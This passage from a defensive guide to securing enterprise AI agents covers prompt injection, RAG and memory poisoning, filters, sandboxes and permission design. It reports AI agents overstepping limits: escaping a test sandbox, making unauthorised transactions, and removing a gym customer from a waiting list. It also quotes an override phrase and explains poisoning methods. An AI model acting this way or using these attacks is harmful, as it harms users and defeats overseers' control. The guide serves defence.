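The setting matters as much. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one breach reached 78.6% by the 200th. A company whose agent reads email should ask for test results on email and treat a coding score as nearly irrelevant.

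Developers also test with and without safeguards, such as classifiers that run beside the model. With Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. With Opus 4.8 in a browser, they cut the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, though zero in 129 is consistent with a true rate of about 2%. A company that builds its own agent also has to check which safeguards come with model access and which exist only in the vendor's products.

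The most useful comparisons come from Gray Swan, which has run attacks from its competitions against many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, publishes such results for each model, and the company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst results for prompt injection, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a result for Kimi. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

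| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

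GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI used different selections of attacks, so rows from different publishers are only roughly comparable. Still, Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra, since it did ten times better than Sol in one test and Astra did about three times better than Sol in the other. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and iAfrica puts Anthropic's models close behind the two Geminis on the tracker.

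Gray Swan is independent of any single developer but works with them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported on a large public indirect injection competition, include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. The larger limitation is that these benchmarks, like AgentDojo, use a fixed set of attacks, so the rates are best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker would achieve.

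Buyers should also ask about the exact version, because variants of the same model can differ in how well they resist prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that in OpenAI's own indirect tests, the attack success rate was 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Sol was the most robust of the three. Newer model families vary too. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol failed on 2.87% of OpenAI's indirect attacks, roughly 14 times Astra's rate. If a contract lets the vendor swap one variant for another, the buyer could end up with a less robust model without noticing.

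The model also affects how often the agent overreaches when nobody is attacking. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though each task had a safe way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. Adding a written policy on when to ask the user first reduced the rates to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary work should go wrong far less often. But the policy only works if the model follows it, and both models still made some unauthorised transactions. The invoice agent's rule that every payment needs a purchase order applies whether or not the model asks first.

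### Filters and classifiers

A filter inspects text and flags what looks like an attack. The simplest kind checks text against a list of known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on such lists because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Classifiers, which are usually models themselves, can recognise some rewordings. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that work on the model's input, on its output, or on the activity inside the model while it runs. Attackers adapt to classifiers too. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned when the tracker launched that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

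A filter that blocks attacks can also stop an agent from finishing its task. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including any data the agent needs. In one test, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

Suppose a filter on the invoice agent's mailbox catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In a month with 20 hostile emails and 4,000 invoices, it would catch 19 hostile emails and flag 40 genuine invoices, so about two-thirds of the flagged emails would be genuine. If the filter deletes flagged emails, the company pays 40 invoices late. If it sends them to a clerk who needs three minutes for each, the review takes about three hours and costs $150 a month. That is affordable, but the company must ask any vendor for the false alarm rate as well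 as the catch rate, preferably measured on its own mail.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for combining detection filters with deterministic controls, because deterministic controls alone may not give the right balance between security and usefulness. It adds that security should not rest on detection alone. David C puts more weight on deterministic safeguards and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection. He would choose vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. The two positions are compatible, and the difference in emphasis mostly affects how much to spend on the filter.

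The map helps the company decide where to use filters. A filter in front of the form-filling model mainly saves the clerks from correcting wrong amounts. No software rule can tell a fair email summary from a slanted one, so training and filters are the only automatic controls for the model that summarises emails. The company should spend its filter budget on that model.

Where a filter sits also matters. In *SafeHarness*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter outside the harness may have no record that a poisoned document led to the tool call it is checking, and that a warning from one check often doesn't reach the next. Their system puts the checks inside the harness. It labels each text with its source, checks proposed tool calls, limits what the tools can do and can roll the system back to an earlier state. If warnings accumulate, it applies stricter checks and takes away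 tools.

This cut the attack success rate by about 42% on average compared with no protection, across several harnesses and attacks. Many attacks still worked, even though the system included deterministic checks on tools. A buyer can still use the idea by asking whether a filter's warning can reach the harness and tighten the limits on the agent's next actions.

### Connecting the tools

In direct *function calling*, the company's developers write each tool's name, description and parameters into the agent's code. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to data, tools and other software. With MCP, a program called a server supplies the list of tools and their descriptions when the agent connects. Someone outside the company often writes the server and may also run it. This makes adding a tool much easier, but it also lets an outsider put text into the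 agent's context before any email arrives.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by running 3,250 attack scenarios, set in finance and healthcare, on seven models. The attacks included prompt injection, malformed tool arguments, overloading the system, intercepting messages and planting unauthorised tools. Some used a single technique, some combined several, and some were chains in which each step had to succeed before the next could start.

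| Result | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Overall attack success rate | 73.5% | 62.59% |
| Relatively more exposed to | Attacks on the surrounding software | Attacks through the model |

Chained attacks succeeded in 91–96% of cases. This is surprising because each step in a five-step chain must work about 98% of the time for the whole chain to work 91% of the time. Either the early steps made the later ones much easier or the default set-ups in the test had weak defences. Models with stronger reasoning were better at detecting threats but easier to exploit.

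The 11-point difference between the two approaches is a poor reason to choose MCP. The overall rate depends on which attacks the researchers included and in what proportions, and the models tested date from 2025. Some of the attacks also rely on a weak design that neither approach requires. In the banking example, the limit of $10,000 per transfer is written in the model's standing instructions, and the attacker injects an instruction to ignore it. If the payment software enforces the limit, this attack fails under both approaches.

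The finding that MCP exposes the model more does fit the map. One of the invoice agent's paths begins with an altered description of the mail tool. With function calling, that description changes only when one of the company's developers changes it. The company has a handful of tools and rarely replaces them, so direct function calling suits it better. MCP makes more sense for a company that connects dozens of outside services, provided it adds the missing checks itself. MCP can let users grant access to a tool for a single task, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that the security of such controls depends on how carefully people implement them.

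The main missing check is *version pinning*. An employee reads and approves a tool's description and parameters, and the harness stores a fingerprint of them, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. Each time the harness loads the tool, it recalculates the fingerprint and refuses the tool if the result differs from the stored one. SafeHarness makes a similar check. Pinning can miss changes to a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the maker can change what the tool does without changing its description. For contracts or payments, the company should prefer a tool it can install itself at a fixed version. Text returned by any outside tool remains untrusted, wherever the tool runs.

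Approved registries help a company choose tools. The Forum describes developers who route outside connections through directories of vetted tools, while users and companies can still add their own. A tool from outside the directory can first run in a sandbox, without real data. Vetting covers only the version that was checked, so a registry that doesn't pin tools to that version protects the company only until the next update. The company should also decide who may add tools, since a clerk who connects a calendar service adds its maker to the threat model.

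### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections it is allowed to use. The invoice agent needs one for the software that opens attachments, because a stranger's PDF could exploit a flaw in that software without involving the language model. In a sandbox with no network connection, the software can only return text to the harness.

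Sandboxes fail when their limits are looser than people believe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI then tightened the isolation of its models. An invoice agent is a much milder case, but the incident is a reason to try to escape the sandbox before trusting the sandbox to contain the agent.

Limits on outgoing traffic restrict the addresses that the agent's software can contact. They would stop a hijacked component from sending contract prices to a thief's server, but they do not check what it sends to the addresses it is allowed to contact. If the agent can reach the company's mail server, it can send mail to anyone. The mail software therefore has to enforce the rule that a session writes only to the supplier's address on file, and it has to check copied recipients as well as the main one.

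Web links need separate treatment because a link can carry a secret in its address, as in EchoLeak. The Forum describes systems that let an agent automatically fetch an address only if it is already publicly indexed. This works because an address that was public before the session can't contain a secret the agent has just read. An attacker could still learn something from which of several public pages the agent visits. The invoice agent doesn't need to fetch links, so the company can block them.

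### A selection table for the invoice agent

| Component | Threat it answers | Evidence to demand | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that fills in the form | Injected text that changes a field | Accuracy on the company's own invoices and scans | A wrong amount for a real supplier, up to the value of the order |
| Model that summarises emails and drafts proposals | Injected text that misleads a clerk | Success rates for 1, 15 and 100 attempts on email; an attacker who adapts; results with and without safeguards; the exact version | A clerk believes a false summary or approves a bad proposal |
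| Marking of untrusted text | Injections copied from elsewhere | Results with and without marking on the chosen model | The same exposure as without marking |
| Filter on incoming mail | Recognisable injections | Catches and false alarms on the company's mail; share of real tasks finished during an attack | Hostile text reaches models that have no tools; genuine invoices may arrive late |
| Mail tool | An altered description that copies messages to an outsider | A version the company can install and fix; refusal to load after a one-word change | The mail software still rejects addresses that aren't on file |
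| Tool connection | An unapproved tool or server | A log showing that the harness refused a tool missing from its list | The new tool's maker can read what the agent sends it and put text in the context |
| Sandbox for attachments | A file that attacks the software opening it | Failed attempts to reach the network and other files from inside | The attacker controls that software and whatever else the sandbox can reach |
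| Limits on outgoing traffic | Contract prices sent to an outside server | Failed connections to unlisted addresses; a list of what each allowed service will forward | Data leaves through an allowed service |

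## Deciding what enters the knowledge base and how far to trust it

The model, filters and tool connections do little against a false document that contains no instructions. If a page in the invoice agent's knowledge base says that Harlow Paper's invoices need no purchase order, a model that follows its instructions will repeat this to any clerk who asks. The payment software would still block payment without an order, but a clerk who believes the page may create one. The company therefore has to decide which documents enter the store, which questions each may be used to answer, and who may read them.

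### How a document reaches the model

Researchers call a system that searches a store before the model answers *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, describe the usual steps:

1. Software splits each document into *chunks* of limited length. In their tests, chunks of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, worked well.
2. It indexes each chunk by counting its words, by converting it into an *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), or both.
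3. When a question arrives, it calculates how similar each chunk is to the question and ranks the chunks.
4. It puts the *k* highest-ranked chunks into the context, and the model answers from them. The tests described here use a *k* of 3, 5 or 10.

The retrieval ranking doesn't depend on whether a chunk is true or who wrote it. Anyone who can add a document can make it resemble a likely question, and because the retriever returns a fixed number of chunks, *k*, each planted chunk that gets in pushes out another. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that this can remove legitimate evidence before the model follows any malicious instruction.

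### What an attacker has to achieve

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a planted text works only if the search retrieves it and the model then gives the false answer it contains. Each planted text in the study had two parts, one that resembled the question and one that asserted the false answer.

PoisonedRAG reports a simulated attack using 100 questions from each of three public data sets. GPT-4 invented a wrong answer to each question, and the attacker planted five texts per question in the knowledge base. The attacker could not read the knowledge base or query the model, and in the stricter setting could not use the retrieval software either. In that setting, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, whose knowledge base held 2.7 million texts. The rates were 99% and 91% for the other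 two data sets, whose knowledge bases held 5.2 and 8.8 million texts.

Their comparison with other kinds of planted text, on Natural Questions, shows why both conditions matter:

| Planted text | Share of fetched texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| Text tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
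| A false passage without the matching part | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

A false fact worked better than an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss the stronger attack.

These figures come from older models, and the set-up favoured the attacker. The system fetched five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the false texts could fill the whole context. The attack succeeded less often when the system fetched more texts than the attacker had planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer.

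However, one planted text can be enough. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reused the PoisonedRAG texts against Llama-3-8B, a small model that again read five passages per question. With one planted passage, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 answers on the HotpotQA data set, up from 17 with a clean store. Some of those answers mentioned the false claim only to doubt it, and a second model, acting as judge, counted 35 that endorsed it. With five planted passages on Natural Questions, the false answer appeared 92 times, and in 91 of those cases a single planted passage was enough to reproduce it. Limiting how many documents a supplier may upload would therefore not protect the company.

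### How realistic the attacker's access is

The early attacks look weaker in realistic systems. Hu and colleagues found that splitting a document can cut the planted text in two, and that users rarely type the exact question the attacker expected. Rewording the question reduced the success of the early attacks by a further 40–50%. A company that tested its system with those attacks could wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

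They then trained a small model to write planted texts that survive splitting and rewording. Their attacker knows nothing about the target system, cannot query it, and can only prepare a document that the system will take in. With one planted text of about 30 words per question, the attack succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for the best older method. Rewording the questions reduced the success rate by only 7%. With a *reranker*, a second model that reorders the fetched chunks by relevance, the success rate was 78%.

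That access is realistic for the invoice agent, because a supplier that uploads a product sheet has it. *RAGuard* (2026), which presents a defence, assumes a similar attacker, who can write to the store through user-generated content, wiki edits or crawled web pages but has no access to the model's parameters, the users' questions or the prompt. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes write access to part of the store, with no control over questions, as the common threat model. It adds that tests with a single attacker can give misleading results when several attackers compete over the same question, which matters more for a system that searches the web than for a company's private store.

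Some studies also assume the attacker knows the parameters of the embedding model. This is plausible, since many systems use a public model, but the knowledge hardly helped in PoisonedRAG, where attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 97% of the time with or without it. So a company gains little by keeping its choice of embedding model secret.

The strongest target that Hu and colleagues name is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Newer models may notice more contradictions between a document and what they learned in training. But a model can't work out from general knowledge when this company requires a purchase order, so for private rules it has only the documents to go on.

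An attacker may also want to stop the system from answering. Needle-in-RAG reports that one "blocker" document can make a system refuse to answer particular questions. If the agent stops answering questions about late-payment penalties, the supplier that charges them may benefit.

### An ingestion procedure

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that once a system has crawled and indexed a planted page, the attack has in effect already happened. The best time to check a page is therefore before indexing. Research on poisoning concentrates on attacks and answer-time defences, so the procedure below applies ordinary document control to the invoice agent.

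The company now shortens the map's list of who may write to each source. Suppliers upload only to an inbox, not to the store, and the agent has read-only credentials.

For every document, the software records who submitted it, from which account and when, and who drafted the text. The submitter and the drafter differ for contracts, which the company's lawyers file but the suppliers' lawyers partly write. The software copies this record to each chunk so that a supplier's clause can still be traced to the supplier after the document is split.

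**Quarantine and review.** New documents wait in an area that the search cannot reach. Software extracts the plain text, and the reviewer reads that instead of the original PDF, which can hide text by setting it in white on a white page. The software can also run a retrieval test. It searches for, say, 200 questions that clerks often ask, with and without the new document, and flags the document if it reaches the top five for an unrelated question. Harlow's product sheet, for example, should not appear when someone asks about purchase orders. The test is more likely to catch an attack that survives rewording, because the company's wording of the question doesn't have to match the attacker's. It can't catch a document aimed at a question that isn't on the list in some form.

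A reviewer can still approve a plausible lie. The reviewer therefore compares a contract annex with the signed copy, and someone other than the author approves each policy.

**Versions and rollback.** The store keeps every earlier version, so staff can restore it to any date. Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, reported by Help Net Security, recommends immutable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Restoring the store corrects only future answers. To find the damage already done, the company needs a log of which chunks were in the context for each answer. If staff discover a false annex in June, they can use the log to find which answers since April had it in context and which payments followed.

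Each document has an expiry date, after which the search ignores it. Eventually, a forged page that nobody notices drops out of the results, as does a genuine policy that nobody has remembered to update.

| Source | Who may submit | Check before indexing | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment policies | Finance staff | A second member of finance approves | One year |
| Contracts and annexes | Company lawyers | Comparison with the signed copy | End of the contract |
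| Product sheets | Suppliers, through the inbox | Text extraction and the retrieval test | Six months |
| Web pages | Nobody | The agent doesn't need them | – |

The cost depends mostly on the contracts. If a lawyer has to compare 12 documents a month, at 20 minutes each and $150 an hour, the company pays $600 a month. That is a reason to keep contracts out of the store if clerks rarely ask about them.

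A company that crawls the web can't review every page, and site owners may plant false statements for it to collect. Hu and colleagues propose that owners do this to punish systems that copy their pages without permission.

### Agent memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the solution to an earlier task, and retrieve them later. This *memory* is a knowledge base that the agent writes, so anyone whose text reaches the agent's context may indirectly write to it. Reviewing the stored contracts doesn't help if the agent can save "Harlow's invoices need no purchase order" to memory after reading Harlow's email.

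Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory when the agent fetches it during a routine web search. Weeks later, the document affects an unrelated session, and nothing looks unusual at either point. The survey cites MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants memory entries just by sending queries. MINJA has a 98.2% success rate at planting entries, but this doesn't measure how often they later cause harm. Another study in the survey found that planted entries can change which steps an agent takes in later tasks.

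The simplest choice for the invoice agent is to have no memory. Clerks' corrections can go to the developers, who change the form or the program. If the company later wants the agent to remember something, such as which suppliers send scans, these rules would limit the damage:

- The agent writes to memory only through fixed fields, for example a supplier number and a choice between "scan" and "text". As on the invoice form, there is no field for notes.
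- Every entry inherits the label of the least trusted text in the session that produced it, in line with the tracking of information flow inside the agent.
- Memory about one supplier is available only in sessions about that supplier.
- Entries expire after 90 days, and clerks can see and delete them.

Many products offer automatic summaries of past conversations, which break the first of these rules. A buyer should check whether the summaries can be switched off.

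### Why a trust score is a weak defence

Once every chunk has a record of its origin, the search can use that record. A *trust label* shows where a text came from and what it may influence. A *trust score* is a number for how much the system relies on a source. The search combines this score with similarity to rank the chunks.

Suppose a clerk asks when an invoice needs a purchase order. The company's policy has a similarity of 0.78 to the question and a trust score of 1.0. A supplier has uploaded a document that imitates the question closely, with a similarity of 0.93 and a trust score of 0.5. The company could combine the numbers in two obvious ways:

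| | Internal policy | Supplier's upload | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × trust | 0.824 | 0.844 | The upload |
| similarity × trust | 0.780 | 0.465 | The policy |

In the weighted sum, the policy gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points from its higher trust, and the upload gains 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 from its higher similarity, so the upload ranks above the policy. The policy would rank higher if the weight on trust were above about 0.23. But the attacker controls the similarity, while the weight was tuned using ordinary questions, probably to make the answers more relevant.

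Multiplication looks much safer, since an upload with a trust score of 0.5 can never score above 0.5. It still fails when the company's own documents answer a question poorly. If the best internal page had a similarity of only 0.45, the upload would outrank it with a score of 0.465. Attackers can look for these gaps by guessing what a company is unlikely to have written down.

Lowering the upload's rank protects the company only if it keeps the upload out of the context altogether. The system fetches several chunks, so with multiplication the upload may still come second and enter the context next to the policy. Dahal and Xiong's tests show that a single false passage among five can decide the answer.

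A hard rule does that. The company lists which sources may answer which questions, and ordinary software removes all other chunks before the ranking starts:

| Question | Sources that may answer |
|---|---|
| When does an invoice need a purchase order? | Payment policies |
| What prices did Harlow agree to? | Harlow's signed contract |
| What weight is this paper? | Harlow's product sheets |
| Anything else | None; the clerk asks a colleague |

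The upload now has no effect on the first question, however closely its wording matches the question, and it can't act as a blocker. Nobody has to choose a weight for it. As with the limits on requests, the clerk picks the type of question with a button. If the company wants free-text questions, a model could sort them, provided that it is given only the clerk's words and no documents.

The rule makes the system somewhat less useful, because the clerk gets no answer when the payment policies don't cover a question, even if a contract contains a good one. The company must not add a fallback that searches everything when the approved source has nothing, because attackers would then target the questions that source doesn't cover. A general research assistant can't have a complete table of question types, so it would have to rely on scores and on showing its users where each claim came from.

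Hard rules and scores are both vulnerable to a compromised account. If a thief steals a finance employee's password and uploads a false policy with a similarity of 0.93, the false policy gets a trust score of 1.0. It beats the real policy by 0.944 to 0.824 in the sum and by 0.93 to 0.78 in the product, and the hard rule also lets it through. The hard rule limits the damage somewhat, because a finance account can't change what the system says about contracts. Quarantine stops the false policy because it requires a second person's approval, which a thief with one password can't give.

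The score also has to come from the company's own records. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes attacks that use natural-looking documents with signals of authority. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the planted text opens by citing an invented government department. A model asked to rate how trustworthy a document looks would be rating the attacker's writing. Dates and search rankings are no better as evidence, because attackers can manipulate both.

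### Answering from each document separately

Some defences accept that a false document may reach the model and try to limit its influence on the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built the best-known one, RobustRAG. It works like this for a short question:

1. The system fetches ten passages and gives the model one at a time, so that a false passage can't affect how the model reads the others.
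2. The model answers from each passage or replies that it doesn't know.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts once per answer, so repeating a lie inside one document achieves nothing.
4. Software drops the rare keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the rest without seeing any passage.

A second version combines the answers earlier. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and software adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. Because no probability exceeds 1, one false passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

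The design allows a mathematical guarantee, as a simple vote on a yes-or-no question shows. If the attacker can plant one passage, it pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage and leaves nine. Suppose five of those lead to "yes", two to "no" and two to "don't know", so the lead is 3. The planted passage adds at most one vote to "no", so "yes" wins whatever the attacker writes. If the attacker can plant three passages, seven genuine ones remain. With four votes for "yes" and two for "no", the lead is 2, and three planted votes can reverse the result. For the guarantee to hold, the lead among the remaining genuine passages has to be larger than the number of planted passages.

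Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering data set. On RealtimeQA, which covers current events, ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly without an attack. RobustRAG answered 71% correctly, and for 38% of the questions it was guaranteed to be correct whatever an attacker put into one of the ten passages. Its other correct answers may also survive an attack. On multiple-choice questions the guaranteed share was 71%. When the researchers ran actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from as much as 97% to 15% or less.

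RobustRAG's guarantee shrinks as the number of planted passages grows, and reaches zero at five out of ten. No other design that relied only on the passages could do much better, because half of them would be false. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval and did worse on longer texts. On short biographies, its keyword version scored 64.8 out of 100, compared with 78.4 for ordinary retrieval. Putting several passages in each group recovers some accuracy, but leaves fewer independent answers to count.

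The method suits web search, where many independent pages answer the same question and an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a later defence also presented as provably robust, is for web search too. A company's knowledge base, however, usually has one correct document per question. For example, if only one passage covers when invoices need a purchase order, a single planted passage produces a tie. Copying the policy ten times would give it more votes, but then the company might as well use the hard rule and fetch only the policy.

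### What tests of these defences leave out

Dahal and Xiong compared adapted versions of several defences on the same questions. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and then has the model compare what remains with its own knowledge. KeywordAgg is their adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword version. The simplest defence was an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage among five, these were the results for 100 questions from Natural Questions:

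| Defence | Answers containing the false claim | Answers endorsing it, according to the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 70 | 55 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

The instruction made the answers worse, which is another reason not to rely on prompts. TrustRAG scores worse than KeywordAgg when a tester searches the answers for the false claim, but much better when a judge decides whether each answer endorses it. Dahal and Xiong checked 40 HotpotQA answers by hand and found that the search often counted answers that mentioned the false claim while rejecting it.

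With five planted passages, KeywordAgg failed in most cases, as the mathematics predicts, and the judge found endorsement in 57% of the answers it could classify. TrustRAG stayed at 3%, probably because it can fall back on what the model already knows. This fallback would help less with a company's private rules. TrustRAG also gave many vague answers. On 200 questions with a clean store, the judge couldn't tell whether 139 of its answers were correct.

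Detectors that look for odd patterns in the similarity scores had a more serious problem. On HotpotQA, with thresholds set to a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, two of them caught 59 of 60 poisoned answers when the attacker had planted one passage, but none of 96 when the attacker had planted five. A single planted passage stands out from the four genuine ones, but five planted passages resemble one another, so none stands out. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 98% detection rate by reporting only the test with one planted passage.

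These were adapted versions of the systems, and the main model was small, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the choice of test clearly matters. A buyer should ask how many of the fetched passages the testers planted, how they decided that an attack had succeeded, and how the defence did on clean questions. A buyer should also look for a list of exclusions like RAGuard's. Its developers tested it against false facts but not against documents that flood the store to hide relevant ones, and they note that a planted text engineered to produce the same wrong answer consistently could escape detection.

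### Filtering by the user's own permissions

The knowledge base can also reveal accurate information to people who shouldn't see it. If the search runs under the agent's own account and that account can read every contract, a clerk who handles office supplies could find out what the company pays its law firm. Instructing the model to withhold this information does not guarantee that it will. The AWS and SANS guidance instead recommends using the company's existing access system to limit the search to what the user may see, and filtering the results before they reach the model's context.

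For the invoice agent, the search would work in this order:

1. The clerk's login identifies the clerk to the search software. The model doesn't supply the name, because injected text could then change it.
2. The software looks up which suppliers and document types the clerk may read.
3. It ranks only the chunks that the clerk may read and that the hard rule allows for this type of question.
4. The top five go into the context.

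Applying permissions after ranking would be worse. If the clerk weren't allowed to read four of the top five chunks, the answer would be based on the remaining one, even though the store might hold four more that the clerk could read.

The index needs current permissions as well as current documents. Many search systems copy access rights into the index when they add a document. If the company updates that copy once a night, an employee who changes departments in the morning can still search the old department's files until that night's update. For sensitive documents, the software should check the fetched chunks against the live access system before passing them on.

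Saved answers need permissions too. If the system reuses a price comparison it made for a manager, a clerk could receive prices from contracts the clerk can't open. Reader labels like those in FIDES prevent this if the system also attaches them to saved answers, summaries and memory entries.

Permissions don't detect poisoned documents, so a clerk who may read Harlow's annex will receive the false clause in it. But if each search covers only one supplier, that clause can't affect answers about any other supplier. The tools that act on those answers also need to be limited to one supplier at a time.

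## Dividing permissions and duties between agents

The company also has to decide what each part of its system may do, on whose behalf and for how long. These decisions help protect it against hijackers, its own staff, and agents that misbehave without being attacked.

### Three ways to misuse an agent's permissions

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use whatever that agent is allowed to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a system that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation running it adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the authorisation decisions it stored at start-up. The attacker can then call sensitive account functions and move on to agents that handle billing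 and refunds.

A user can also get an agent to do things the user is not permitted to do. The insider needed no technical skill to get the patching agent to delete the firewall logs, and simply added a polite request to a legitimate one.

The third form can occur without an attacker. On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user got what they had asked for but had not approved the method. A filter for hostile text would not have helped, because the problem was how the agent pursued an ordinary request.

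*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested whether telling agents to ask first prevents dangerous actions. Three models were instructed to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted all of them. The other two were more cautious, but they also held up legitimate deletions. Even with the models' randomness setting at zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the limit on dangerous actions.

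### Permission as an overlap

That software can allow an action only when three sets of permissions all contain it:

allowed = what the user may do ∩ what the company has granted the agent ∩ what the task needs

Each form of misuse falls outside at least one set:

| Request | User's rights | Agent's grant | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider asks the patching agent to delete firewall logs | No | Yes | No | Refused |
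| A supplier's email makes the invoice agent send out a competitor's prices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| The invoice agent creates supplier records to clear a backlog | Yes, if a purchasing manager asked | Yes, in a careless design | No | Refused |
| A clerk asks the agent to pay today's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The task is the hardest of the three to write down. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a system that turns a trusted request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate narrows the list of tools, and software checks the effects of each proposed call against the certificate. In the invoice agent, the clerk already sets the task by choosing a button. A general assistant would need a model to work out the task from the user's words, and a vague request would produce a broad permission.

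If the invoice agent runs overnight with no user present, there are no user rights to overlap with its own, so the software refuses everything. It is better to treat the run as a standing request from a named clerk, with whatever rights that clerk holds that night, than to use a service account with wide rights, which removes the limit set by the user's rights. The run then stops when the clerk leaves the company, which is inconvenient but shows that somebody has to take it over.

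In the gym case, only the booking system could have enforced the first set. A customer has no right to remove another customer from a waiting list, whether by hand or through an assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

### From two keys to Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator

The overlap limits what one agent can do. *Separation of duties* goes further by dividing a sensitive task so that no person or component can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder stated an early version for computers, the principle of separation of privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and credited it to an observation by R. Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Once they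 do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information (quoted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*).

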